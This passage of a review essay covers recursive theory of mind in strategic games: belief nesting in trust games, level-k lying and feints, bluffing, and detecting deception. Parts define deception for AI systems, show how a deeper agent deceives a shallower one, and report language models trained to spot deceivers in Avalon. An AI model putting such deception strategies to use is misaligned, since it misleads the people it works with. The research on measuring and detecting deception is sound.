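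After each step, the agent updates its belief b that the world is in state s and the other agent fits model m. Leaving its own action out of the notation, the new belief is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a | m) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(o | s′, a) × P(m′ | m, a, s′),

where a is the other agent's action, o is what the agent itself observed, and the sum runs over all the earlier states, models and actions. The agent first solves each model m to find out what the other agent would do. It then predicts how the world would change and checks the prediction against what it saw. The last factor is where the recursion happens. The agent considers what the other one might have observed and updates that agent's beliefs for it, which may involve updating the other agent's beliefs about the first agent.

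The policy has the same form as in an ordinary POMDP. The value of a belief is

U(b) = max over actions of [expected reward now + γ × expected U(b′)],

where γ is a discount on future rewards. Since b′ includes the partner's beliefs, an action can be worth taking only because it improves the partner's opinion.

Updating beliefs in the trust game is simple because both players see every payment and only guilt is hidden. A player multiplies the old belief in each level of guilt by the probability that someone with that much guilt would have made the payment, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) uses a slower version, in which each of three levels of guilt starts with a count of 1 and gains the probability of each payment under that level. If a payment has probabilities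 of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 under the three levels, exact updating raises belief in the first from 0.33 to 0.67, but its share of the counts rises only to 0.41. Players who learn this slowly don't give up on a partner after a couple of poor repayments.

### Where the nesting has to stop

The trustee's best action depends on what the investor believes, which depends on what the investor thinks the trustee believes, and the game sets no limit on this series. In 1985, Mertens and Zamir showed that an infinite series of beliefs can be defined coherently by constructing a space of types. Each type is a belief about the world and about the other player's type, so one type encodes the whole series. However, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that there are uncountably many types and only countably many programs, so most types do not correspond to any program.

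Their solution is to cut the series off at level 0, which contains no models of minds. Ray and colleagues and Hula and colleagues restrict it further by having each player assume that the partner is exactly one level below. They also count levels differently, since their level-0 player already tries to work out what kind of partner it has. That is first-order theory of mind, so their level-2 player reasons at the third order. Their levels are therefore not comparable with those in the guessing game, where a level-2 player reasons only at the first order.

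An agent with a finite level can never be fully optimal, because it cannot represent a partner at its own level or above. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this limit to the halting problem, since a perfect reasoner would have to model someone who is modelling it. More evidence doesn't help, because a level-2 agent gives a level-3 partner a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

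Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player gives some probability, however small, to how the others really play, they will eventually predict each other well and play something close to a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a set of strategies that satisfies it. If players consider every strategy that a computer program could carry out, the best response is generally one that no program can compute, so a player who responds optimally uses a strategy that the others are not considering.

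Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a solution in 2016 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. The set of strategies available to programs with such a device contains the best responses to that set. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, in which agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Its idealised agents can form consistent predictions of each other and so reach theory of mind of infinite order. These results show that the regress is not a contradiction, but nobody can run the idealised agents exactly, so the results are little help in deciding what a practical predictor must contain.

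### What each level costs

If an agent considers M models of its partner at each level, solving an interactive POMDP of level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead in even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which almost certainly means that the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and with an unlimited horizon no algorithm can solve every case. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) attributes the difficulty to three "curses": there are too many possible states, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, and nesting makes both worse.

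Even a small trust game has an enormous number of possible futures. Hula and colleagues allow each player five choices, expressed as fractions of the available money. If the investor sends nothing, the trustee has nothing to return, so there are 21 possible outcomes per round and about 17 trillion possible ten-round games. Xiang and colleagues had searched every possibility, but only for players who looked no more than two rounds ahead.

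Sampling reduces the computation required. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represented beliefs at every level by collections of samples, which reduced the computation needed to track beliefs but not to search through plans. Hula and colleagues instead sampled possible futures, using a tree search that focuses on promising moves. For players who look two rounds ahead, this was 200 times faster than the exhaustive search. It also made it practical to model players who look seven rounds ahead, and they behaved nearly the same as players who look nine rounds ahead.

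They also found that some levels are redundant. A level-0 trustee doesn't think its repayments will change the investor's behaviour, so it has no reason to plan. An investor who models this trustee (level 1) therefore behaves exactly like one who models a trustee who doesn't think about the investor at all (level 0). In this game only levels 0 and 2 are distinct for investors, and only levels 0 and 1 for trustees. Ray and colleagues had not noticed this, so some of their categories predicted identical behaviour.

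### Fits to human play

Ray and colleagues fitted their model to 48 pairs of students who played anonymously and 54 pairs who had met. For each pair, they looked for the levels, initial beliefs and type of trustee that made the observed payments most probable. In the anonymous pairs, they classified 48% of trustees as fair, and investors got back 120% of what they had sent, compared with 30% and 109% in the pairs who had met. When they tested the method on simulated games, it tended to overestimate the trustees' levels. They did not compare the model with a simpler one, and wrote that it explained only the coarse features of people's play.

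Xiang and colleagues used the same data and added 93 pairs, 55 of which included a trustee with borderline personality disorder. They placed 102 of the 195 investors at level 0, 49 at level 1 and 44 at level 2. Level-0 investors sent little throughout. Investors at levels 1 and 2 sent large amounts at first and earned significantly more, and those at level 2 sent less towards the end.

Hula and colleagues refitted all 195 pairs with three levels of guilt and planning horizons of 0, 2 or 7 rounds. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the players' choices, calculated from the log-likelihoods for all ten rounds.

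| Model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among five options | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Xiang and colleagues, looking up to two rounds ahead | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Hula and colleagues, looking up to seven rounds ahead | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The 2012 model did no better than chance on trustees once Hula and colleagues allowed for statistical error. The new model did better than chance, but so did a version that always looked two rounds ahead, which means the longer horizon does not fully explain the improvement.

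For a typical investor, the new model makes the ten choices about 80 times as probable as random choice does. But that is with the best of about 15 combinations of level, guilt and horizon, picked after seeing those ten choices. Dividing by 15 to correct for this selection leaves a factor of about five. Over 195 investors, that is convincing evidence that their choices weren't random, but beating chance is a weak test of the model.

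Xiang and colleagues did test one competitor, a reinforcement learner that disliked unequal outcomes and learned from its rewards without modelling its partner. The best-fitting version learned nothing and chose at random. Neither they nor Hula and colleagues report how well a habit would fit the data, such as sending the same amount as last time. This matters because Hula and colleagues noticed that the 2012 model assumed level-0 investors never update their beliefs about the trustee, and that it fitted much better with this assumption than without it. So the model treated just over half of the investors, those it classified as level-0, as learning nothing about their partner in ten rounds.

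The trustee's choices can also be modelled without beliefs. *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification* (2010) describes a computer trustee that looks at the last three investments and repayments, finds similar moments in recorded games with healthy trustees and uses those records to choose its repayment. Like the flat-rate account of the kettle reviews, this model should do well as long as the game stays the same, but it would have no basis for adjusting if the experimenter announced that the game would last four rounds. A fair comparison would fit this model and the belief-based one to the ordinary game and test them on a changed one, which none of these studies did.

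Hula and colleagues raise a similar objection, that a large enough set of hidden states, each describing a different sort of partner, could in principle replace the nested beliefs. They prefer nesting partly because it is easier to interpret and partly because of Xiang and colleagues' brain scans of the investors. In level-0 investors, activity in the striatum, a region that responds to unexpected rewards, followed the difference between the repayment and what the investor had expected. In level-2 investors, it followed the difference between their own investment and what they thought the trustee expected. This is some evidence that people use nested beliefs, although the model that predicted the signals also sorted the investors into groups.

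A player's estimated level also depended on the partner so, as in the guessing game, it describes how someone played on one occasion better than it describes the person. Xiang and colleagues found that healthy investors had significantly lower levels when their trustee had borderline personality disorder than when they played an anonymous healthy trustee. Hula and colleagues found that these investors also had shorter planning horizons, and suggested that an erratic partner makes planning ahead pointless. However, in simulations with an impulsive trustee, the model often mistook investors with a horizon of seven for investors with a horizon of two.

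Planning further ahead can matter more than nesting beliefs more deeply. In one simulation, a level-1 trustee with a planning horizon of seven exploited a level-2 investor with a horizon of two for almost the whole game, even though the investor could represent the trustee's deception. Planning horizon may also be a more lasting trait than depth of nesting. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018) fitted a nested model of this kind to adults playing as investors and found that those who had been in an intensive early-childhood programme planned further ahead.

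### Deception at one level and scepticism at the next

Fitted models show which level best describes a player, while simulations can show what each extra level adds. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer who likes apples and oranges to different degrees. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the distances to them. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it. A seller who knows the distances watches this and sets second-round prices that also add up to 10. The buyer must then buy one fruit.

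Suppose an apple is worth 1 to the buyer and is 2 steps away, while an orange is worth 9 and is 8 steps away. A buyer with no theory of mind walks to the orange and gains 9 − 8 = 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8, so the buyer gains about 1 more, for a total of about 2.

A level-1 buyer anticipates the inference and eats the apple, at a loss of 1. The seller now thinks the apple is worth at least 2 and, if nobody's choices are noisy, does best by charging 5.5 for the apple and 4.5 for the orange. The buyer gains 4.5 on the orange, for a total of 3.5. The deception follows from wanting fruit at a low price and having a model of how the seller thinks, as nothing in the buyer's reward favours deception itself.

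A level-2 seller knows that a level-1 buyer will walk to a nearby apple whichever fruit it prefers, so the seller ignores that choice and prices both fruits the same. When the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the level-2 seller takes this as a stronger sign of a real preference than a level-0 seller would. A level-3 buyer therefore has few new ways to deceive the seller and behaves much like a level-1 buyer. Most of the change in behaviour in this game comes from the first two steps of strategic reasoning, so modelling further steps would improve predictions little. Alon and colleagues expect the benefits of deeper reasoning to level off in similar settings, but they tested only this one. They also stress that deception requires opposed interests as well as theory of mind, and relate this to AI alignment.

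### When deeper reasoning backfires

Scepticism is useful only against someone who might be deceiving. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when the partner is simpler than the sceptic expects. Each pair played the ultimatum game 12 times. In this game, a sender proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses.

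The simplest senders either made random offers or followed a rule, starting at zero, offering more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A level-0 receiver could usually tell from the first offer which type it faced. It refused low offers from rule-following senders until they improved, and accepted almost anything from random senders, because refusing them achieved nothing. A level-1 sender exploited this by opening with an offer of between 0.1 and 0.4 of the money to seem random, then dropping to the minimum, which the level-0 receiver kept accepting.

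A level-2 receiver saw through the trick. It refused low offers to pass for a more demanding receiver, which pushed some senders to offer more, but it did badly against the simple senders. It took an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level-0 receiver, because it first had to rule out one that was only pretending to be random. It did even worse against a rule-following sender. An opening offer of zero didn't fit its model of a level-1 sender, so it decided that the sender was random and accepted most of its low offers. The sender would have offered more after a refusal, but the receiver hardly ever refused and so never discovered its mistake.

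This is an example of the missing grain of truth. The level-2 receiver considered only level-1 and random senders, so it had to interpret the rule-following sender as one of those. A receiver that gave some probability to every lower level, as players do in the cognitive hierarchy, could have recognised the simple sender. The error may therefore come more from assuming that everyone else is exactly one level below than from depth itself. Alon and colleagues propose excessive depth as an explanation for paranoia, in which people see hostile plans in innocent behaviour. Their evidence comes entirely from simulations, and they describe an experiment that would test the explanation on people.

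### Noticing that a model is wrong

An agent whose theory of mind is too shallow cannot represent the partner who is deceiving it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, argue that it can still notice that something is wrong. They extend an interactive POMDP with a check on whether the partner's behaviour looks like what any of the agent's models would produce. When the check fails, the agent adopts a defensive policy, such as walking away from the game even if staying would pay better in the short run.

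Ordinary Bayesian updating misses what such a check can catch. Suppose a sender picks one of ten possible offers at random each time. Any particular sequence of 11 offers, whether varied or all identical and low, has a probability of 1 in 100 billion, so a receiver who compares only the probabilities of sequences has no reason to doubt that the sender is random. But a random sender will almost never make the same offer 11 times in a row. The chance is 1 in 10 billion, counting all ten amounts, and a receiver who knows this can conclude that the sender isn't random without knowing what it is doing.

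Alon and colleagues tested the method in the repeated ultimatum game and in a game of pure conflict where only one player knows the payoffs. In both, deeper agents exploited shallower ones less and outcomes were more equal. A deeper agent can learn to anticipate the check, but then it has to behave more like the partner it is pretending to be, which limits what it can take. If the check is too sensitive, an agent will flag every oddity and become as suspicious as the level-2 receiver, even without deep reasoning.

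The method gives a shallow agent some protection from a deeper one and takes much less computation than modelling it, but it does not let the shallow agent predict what the deeper one will do next. So a predictor of strategic text may be able to flag an author as more devious than any it can model, but forecasting that author's next sentence is harder.

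## Lies and how people detect them

The simulated buyer who ate an unwanted apple deceived the seller without saying anything, but people more often deceive each other with statements. An experimenter who knows the facts can measure how far each statement is from the truth, who believes it, and whether the liar considered the listener's beliefs. Researchers have also compared recursive models of lying with simpler ones, whereas the trust-game studies made few such comparisons.

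### What counts as a lie

*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) defines a lie as a message that the sender knows is false and sends to deceive the receiver. A looser definition counts any statement that the speaker believes is false, whether or not they intend to deceive.

A person can lie without deceiving anyone, if nobody believes the lie, and can deceive by saying only true things. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. To apply this definition to AI systems without settling whether those systems have a theory of mind, they define its terms by behaviour, using structural causal games. These are diagrams of a game that show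 what causes what and which player observes what, so one can use them to work out what a player would have done with different information.

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known that it was false.
- An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been achieved.
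- An agent deceives a target about a proposition if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the agent itself does not believe it.

Their main example is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and its enemy, who cannot see its strength, wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak army is retreating. In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army gets 2 points by defending and would get 1 by retreating. By defending, it deceives the enemy, who acts as though the army is strong and would have attacked had it known the army was weak. The deception is also intentional under their test, because a weak army would have retreated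 if the enemy were never going to attack.

The definition excludes accidents and honest mistakes. A submarine that reports the location of a minefield over a noisy channel may mislead another submarine, but it does not intend to. A tennis umpire who miscalls a ball causes a false belief but holds it too. Oddly, under the behavioural test of belief, a strong army that always defends does not count as believing that it is strong, because it would also defend if it were weak. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

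On this definition, deception requires no theory of mind, because the weak army only has to respond to what the enemy does. A liar who thinks "she will believe me" has a first-order thought. A liar who prepares for suspicion, like the kettle promoter who anticipates it, has a second-order thought, and so does a listener who asks what the speaker wants her to believe. A listener who allows for the liar's preparations needs a third-order thought.

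### The marble game

Oey and colleagues built a game in which bigger lies earn more points but are easier to catch. Two players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten in secret and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts the report, the sender gets a point for each red marble reported and the receiver gets a point for each blue one. If the receiver challenges a false report, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver challenges a true report, the receiver gets a 5-point penalty and the sender still gets the points reported.

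The experimenters told players to win by as many points as possible, so the sender's goal is the largest possible lead over the receiver. Suppose the sender drew 4 red marbles and the receiver would never challenge a report of 4. An honest report then gives the sender a lead of −2, and getting caught in any lie gives −10. The table shows how high the chance of being caught can be before each lie stops being worth telling, and how sure the receiver should be before challenging it.

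| Report | Sender's lead if believed | Lying beats honesty if the chance of a challenge is below | Challenging pays if the chance of a lie is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 33% |
| 7 | 4 | 43% | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 20% |

The sender needs the chance of a challenge, which depends on what the receiver thinks senders do. The receiver needs the chance of a lie, which depends on what the sender thinks receivers do. In the model, the receiver's value for challenging a report r is

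Σ U(challenge; r, k) × P(sender reports r after drawing k) × P(k),

where the sum runs over the possible true counts k. The sender's value for reporting r is

U(r accepted) × P(receiver accepts r) + U(r challenged; k) × P(receiver challenges r).

Each formula uses a probability that comes from the other. Two people who want to understand each other can repeat the calculation until it settles, but with opponents it may cycle. If receivers start challenging reports of 10, senders switch to reporting 8, receivers start challenging 8, and 10 becomes safe again. Oey and colleagues avoid this by using noisy choices and the cognitive hierarchy's mixture of opponents who reason at different depths.

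The model predicts that the size of a lie depends on what is in the box. A draw of exactly 7 red marbles has a probability of 12% if half the marbles are red, 20% if four fifths are, and less than 0.1% if only a fifth are, so a report of 7 should look much more suspicious in the last case. The simpler models predict no such effect:

- In one, everybody dislikes big lies and adds a small amount to the truth.
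- In another, some people never lie and the rest add a small amount.
- In a third, the sender wants points but assumes that receivers challenge at random, so every lie should be as big as possible.

In the first experiment, 212 students took turns in the two roles for 100 rounds against a computer they believed was a person. The box was 20% red for some students, 50% for others and 80% for the rest. When senders were paid for red and had drawn 5, their lies averaged 4.80, 5.48 and 6.33 in the three conditions. These averages come from a line fitted to every false report, including mistakes, which may be why the lowest is below the true number, 5. Senders also lied less often when the truth was already good for them, which neither aversion model predicts.

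Receivers responded to both the odds and the sender's motives. When the box was half red, they were least likely to challenge a report of 3.6 if the sender was paid for red and 6.6 if the sender was paid for blue. A receiver who challenged reports only for being unlikely would have been least likely to challenge 5 in both cases.

However, a sender could produce these results without considering the receiver, by choosing lies that the sender would find plausible. In the second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver therefore saw only part of the box, through a window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what the window showed. The whole box might be 20% red while the window showed 80%. What the receiver saw explained about 12% of the variation in the size of lies, compared with 0.3% for what the sender saw. Players never learned whether the receiver had believed a particular report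 and saw only the running scores every few rounds, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error which lies would be believed.

This is good evidence that a model of the liar should include the liar's model of the listener. The nesting it shows is shallow, because "she thinks that the box is mostly red" is a first-order thought. Oey and colleagues concluded that their players were at least level-2 reasoners but could not set an upper limit. They also noted that taking turns in the two roles may have encouraged players to imagine the other side. They did not test the rival explanation that the marbles in the window, which are prominent on the screen, simply influence the sender's number. Replacing the window with a written description of what the receiver had seen would help to separate the two explanations.

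### Stolen snacks and crumbs

In the marble game, the liar and the lie detector each seemed to consider the other, but a study of physical evidence found a difference between the two roles. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine two people sharing an apartment, one of whom takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back to their room.

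Their model has suspects and detectives at two levels. A naive suspect takes the shortest route, and a naive detective assumes this and asks whose shortest route is more likely to have left a crumb there. A sophisticated suspect chooses a route with a low value of

w × length of the route + (1 − w) × chance that a naive detective accuses the suspect,

where w is the importance of a short walk. Such a suspect may go out of their way to leave crumbs near the other resident's door. A sophisticated detective works backwards from that kind of planning, and so learns less from any crumb, just as a reader of kettle reviews learns less from an admitted flaw once promoters use the trick.

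In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes through nine apartments. Half were fetching a snack, and half were stealing one and trying not to leave obvious evidence. The thieves' routes to the fridge were about as long as the others', but their routes back, when crumbs could fall, were about two tiles longer. The model predicted this pattern, though its detours were more than twice as long as people's. A model that picked routes at random did not predict it. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, mostly drew invalid routes, such as ones through walls, and its valid routes for thieves were not longer than those for people fetching a snack.

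In the second experiment, another 100 people saw crumbs and judged who had left them. Those who knew that the thief was trying to avoid blame gave less certain answers, as the model predicts. But Teo and colleagues also fitted a rule that uses only four distances, from each resident to the fridge and to the crumbs. Lower scores in the table mean a better fit, after a penalty for adjustable parameters.

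| Model of the detectives | Ordinary snack | Theft with blame to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 206.2 | 203.0 |
| Every route equally likely | 200.9 | 203.2 |
| Four distances | 207.2 | 184.9 |

In the condition designed to require recursion, the four distances fitted the detectives' answers much better than the recursive model did. People may have found it too hard to reason about a thief who was reasoning about them, or they may have become less sure of everything after hearing that the thief was careful. Teo and colleagues suggest using layouts in which the nearest resident is not the obvious suspect, which would distinguish between the accounts. So far, recursion helps to explain how people planned the deception, but it isn't needed to explain the detectives' answers.

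### Feints and double bluffs

People lie about what they are going to do, as well as about existing facts like marble counts and crumbs. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, used a simplified version of the 1944 Allied invasion of Europe. The Allies could land at Calais, which was closer to England, or at Normandy, and they placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest they would land at Calais. A talk on the same example, *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, gives the Allies these payoffs, and the Germans get the opposite.

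| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

In equilibrium the fake army achieves nothing. If the Germans could learn anything useful from it, they would gain by using it, and since every German gain is an Allied loss, the Allies would do better to send an uninformative signal. Both sides therefore randomize as if there had been no message. With these payoffs, the Allies attack Calais 40% of the time and the Germans defend it 60% of the time. But people do fool their enemies with feints, so equilibrium leaves out something important.

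Crawford's explanation uses level-k with a different starting point from the guessing game, where level 0 picks a number at random. Here a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the message, because people start by understanding a message's literal meaning. A sender lies if they expect to be believed. A receiver who expects a lie does the opposite of what the message suggests, and a sender who expects this response tells the truth.

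Crawford's *Deceived while Rational* (2019) discusses an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Cao Cao is fleeing and must choose between an easy main road and the difficult Huarong Road. His enemy Kongming lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick to keep him off an undefended road, so he takes the Huarong Road and is caught. The message sent by the fires was literally true but still deceived him. Both generals explain their reasoning in the novel, and Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3.

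A true message is hard to explain because it can come from an honest author at level 0 or from one like Kongming at level 3, who expects the reader to assume a lie. Most authors take few steps of reasoning, so honesty is the more likely explanation unless there is other evidence about the author.

Crawford's account also addresses why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, where a win was worth twice as much. He assumes that some players are level-k and others are sophisticated, meaning that they know how common each type is and respond optimally. If sophisticated players are common, messages again have no effect. If they are rare, sophisticated senders send the message that fools the most common level-k receivers and take the smaller win, and they don't try for the larger one in any sensible equilibrium. Sophisticated receivers can be fooled too, because they are responding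 to a population made up mostly of simpler senders. Crawford acknowledges that the actual decision in 1944 had many other causes, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

### Where senders look

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tested a similar model in the laboratory, modelled on stock analysts who exaggerate a company's prospects. A sender sees a secret number S from 1 to 5 and sends a message, also from 1 to 5. The receiver then chooses an action A from 1 to 5. The payoffs are

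receiver: 110 − 20 × |S − A|^1.4
sender: 110 − 20 × |S + b − A|^1.4

where b, which both players know, is 0, 1 or 2. The receiver wants to match the secret number, and the sender wants the receiver to choose a number b higher. If S = 2 and b = 2, a receiver who chooses 4 gives the sender 110 points and gets about 57.

In the level-k version, a level-0 sender reports S, a level-1 sender reports S + b to a receiver who believes it, and a level-2 sender reports S + 2b to a receiver who subtracts b. Level 1 requires first-order theory of mind here, since the sender expects to be believed, but it required none in the guessing game.

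When b = 2, messages carry no information in the only equilibrium, and the receiver always chooses 3. In the experiment the messages did carry some information. The correlations between the secret numbers, the messages and the actions were about 0.3, and receivers believed the messages more than they should have. Wang and colleagues classified 18% of senders as level 0, 25% as level 1, 25% as level 2, 14% as sophisticated and 18% as equilibrium players. If most senders start from the truth and take one or two steps away from it, their messages will still contain some truth.

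The choices alone don't show how senders made them, so the researchers also tracked senders' eyes as they read a table of payoffs. Level-2 senders tended to look at the payoffs for three actions, the ones a receiver would take after believing the true number, the level-1 lie or the level-2 lie. Level-1 senders concentrated on the first two. This is some of the best evidence that people work through the steps instead of just behaving as if they did. The evidence is stronger for level 2, because the experimenters didn't show b on the screen, and any sender had to look at the same payoffs as a level-1 reasoner to work it out.

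Senders also spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true number as on those for any other number. A receiver doesn't know the true number, so a sender who fully imagined the receiver's position would have spread their attention more evenly. Senders did model the receiver, but their own knowledge influenced how they did it. In the marble game, too, senders' estimates of what the receiver believed were biased towards what the senders themselves could see.

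### Costs, trust and fireflies

People might avoid big lies simply because lying feels bad. In support of this, people hold back from the most profitable lie even when nobody can catch them, which a listener's suspicions cannot explain. Wang and colleagues found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort. The researchers favoured effort, partly because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told slightly bigger lies, averaging 0.88 steps from the truth compared with 0.71. If looking at someone's payoffs is a sign of caring about them, guilt should have made these senders' lies smaller.

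An aversion to lying cannot explain why the size of a lie changes with the contents of a window that only the receiver relies on. It could still determine how often people lie, and Oey and colleagues expect that people are both averse to lying and strategic about it. A good model of liars probably needs to include this aversion as well as the liar's reasoning about the listener.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory challenges recursive accounts of the listener. It holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. On average, people distinguish lies from truths only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. If 5% of statements were lies, for example, someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time, far more often than someone who judged each statement with average accuracy. Working out what each speaker might want would take a lot of effort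 and give a worse result.

The marble game doesn't refute truth-default theory, because its players knew in every round that the other side had a reason to lie. The theory is mainly about when people start to reason about a speaker's motives, and recursive models describe what they do afterwards. Trust is also the starting point in both. Crawford's level-0 receiver believes what they hear, and Wang and colleagues' receivers were still too trusting even though they knew exactly how the sender's interests differed from theirs.

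As far as anyone can tell, some animals deceive without modelling another mind. Females of some *Photuris* firefly species answer the flashes of males of other species by imitating the reply of the males' own females, then eat the males that approach. The male has a false belief in Ward and colleagues' sense, because he acts as though a mate is there and would have stayed away had he known otherwise. Whether the female intends his approach depends on whether she would stop flashing if he were coming anyway, which an experimenter could check. A butterfly with eye-like spots on its wings fails that test because it does not choose to have them.

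Natural selection can explain these signals by their past effects on other animals, much as trial and error can explain a seller's habit of mentioning a minor drawback. Such an explanation has to include how the target responds, but not what the deceiver thinks about the target. It works for a fixed trick in a stable environment and does poorly when the target's beliefs suddenly change. A firefly's reply evolved over many generations, but students in the marble game adjusted their lies to a new window from one round to the next with almost no feedback.

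### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

Poker programs are a harder case, because they bluff flexibly and well. In 2019 Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself and did not adjust to the habits of individual opponents.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one player can bet another $100. This player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and the opponent can't tell which. If the opponent calls, they win $200 against a bluff and lose $100 otherwise, so calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. The bettor reaches that proportion by betting every winning hand and half of the losing ones. Bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. In equilibrium, both players use these frequencies and the bettor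 averages $75 a hand.

The frequency of one half already accounts for the recursion. It is right because an opponent who knew it could not profit from the knowledge, and the opponent's own frequency is right for the same reason. Each player's strategy is a best response to correct beliefs about the other's, so their beliefs about beliefs agree at every order and neither player has to work through them. Self-play can find these frequencies by gradually correcting whatever lost money. Crawford remarks that even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium with enough repetition in unchanging conditions.

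Pluribus does some of this reasoning as it plays. It works out how it would act with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't give its actual hand away. This requires tracking what an observer could infer, but the observer is anyone who knows the strategy, with no beliefs or weaknesses of their own. Self-play of this kind provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but no such proof covers six players.

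A player can therefore deceive successfully without representing the person being deceived, which counts against the idea that anything capable of deceiving must contain a model of its victim's mind. Explaining or predicting a particular player takes more. If the opponent in the example calls 80% of the time, the equilibrium bettor still makes $75 a hand, but a bettor who notices and stops bluffing makes $90. The bettor can't learn from the equilibrium that this opponent calls too often, or why. The equilibrium would also predict a human bettor's behaviour poorly, for the same reason that it predicted people's choices so badly in Zhu and colleagues' games. It is still open how much a predictor of human deceivers needs to model minds.

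### Asking what the speaker wants people to believe

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, built a detector around that kind of explanation. They argue that a deceiver reasons one order above the target, so an investigator should ask two things about each suspect: "what does this player believe?" and "what does this player want me to believe, and why?" The second question requires second-order theory of mind.

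The corpus has 5,000 statements from 250 games of a simplified version of Avalon, in which two of five players secretly work against the others and can sabotage group missions. Most of the statements were written by language models instructed to use a particular tactic, such as a half-truth or a false accusation. After each round, an investigator writes down the case for and against each player, a level of suspicion, what each player believes, and what the strongest suspects want others to believe. These analyses identified both saboteurs by the end of 93% of games. Mission results alone were enough to identify them in only 12 of the 250 games, so most of the evidence came from what the players said.

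The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the analyses. In 25 games kept out of training, the best trained version identified both saboteurs 18 times, compared with 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, also identified both 18 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16 times. In 20 games played by people, training raised the round-by-round score from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60. This score penalises both missed saboteurs and false accusations. Training did not reliably improve the final verdicts.

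The results show that a model can learn to detect this kind of deception, but not that asking about intended beliefs helped, because every trained version learned to answer that question. The natural comparison would be a version trained on the same games without it. The saboteurs' wording may also have given them away. The most skilled ones drew their tactics from lists that loyal players never used, so a detector could learn to recognise those tactics without considering anyone's beliefs. The weaker results with human players are consistent with this. Teo and colleagues' detectives pose the same problem, because relying on a few surface features can catch many of the lies that reasoning about the deceiver's thoughts would catch, at least until deceivers learn which features people use.

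## Persuasion: why weak evidence can backfire

A prosecutor can sway a jury without lying, by choosing which true facts to present. Suppose the prosecutor calls a single witness, whose circumstantial evidence points slightly towards guilt. Some jurors will then think the defendant more likely to be innocent than they did before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect and have studied it using imaginary trials and policy debates.

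Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, and many researchers have treated this as a mistake. On one account, a weak argument distracts people from better arguments that might exist. On another, people expect a minimum strength and mark a claim down when the argument for it falls short. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) suggests that people may instead be reasoning well. For example, jurors might expect a prosecutor who had a fingerprint to show it, so they take a lone circumstantial witness as a sign that there is no fingerprint. This inference depends on what jurors think the prosecutor is trying to do, so the effect should disappear in people who don't expect a speaker to lead with the best evidence.

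### The Stick Contest

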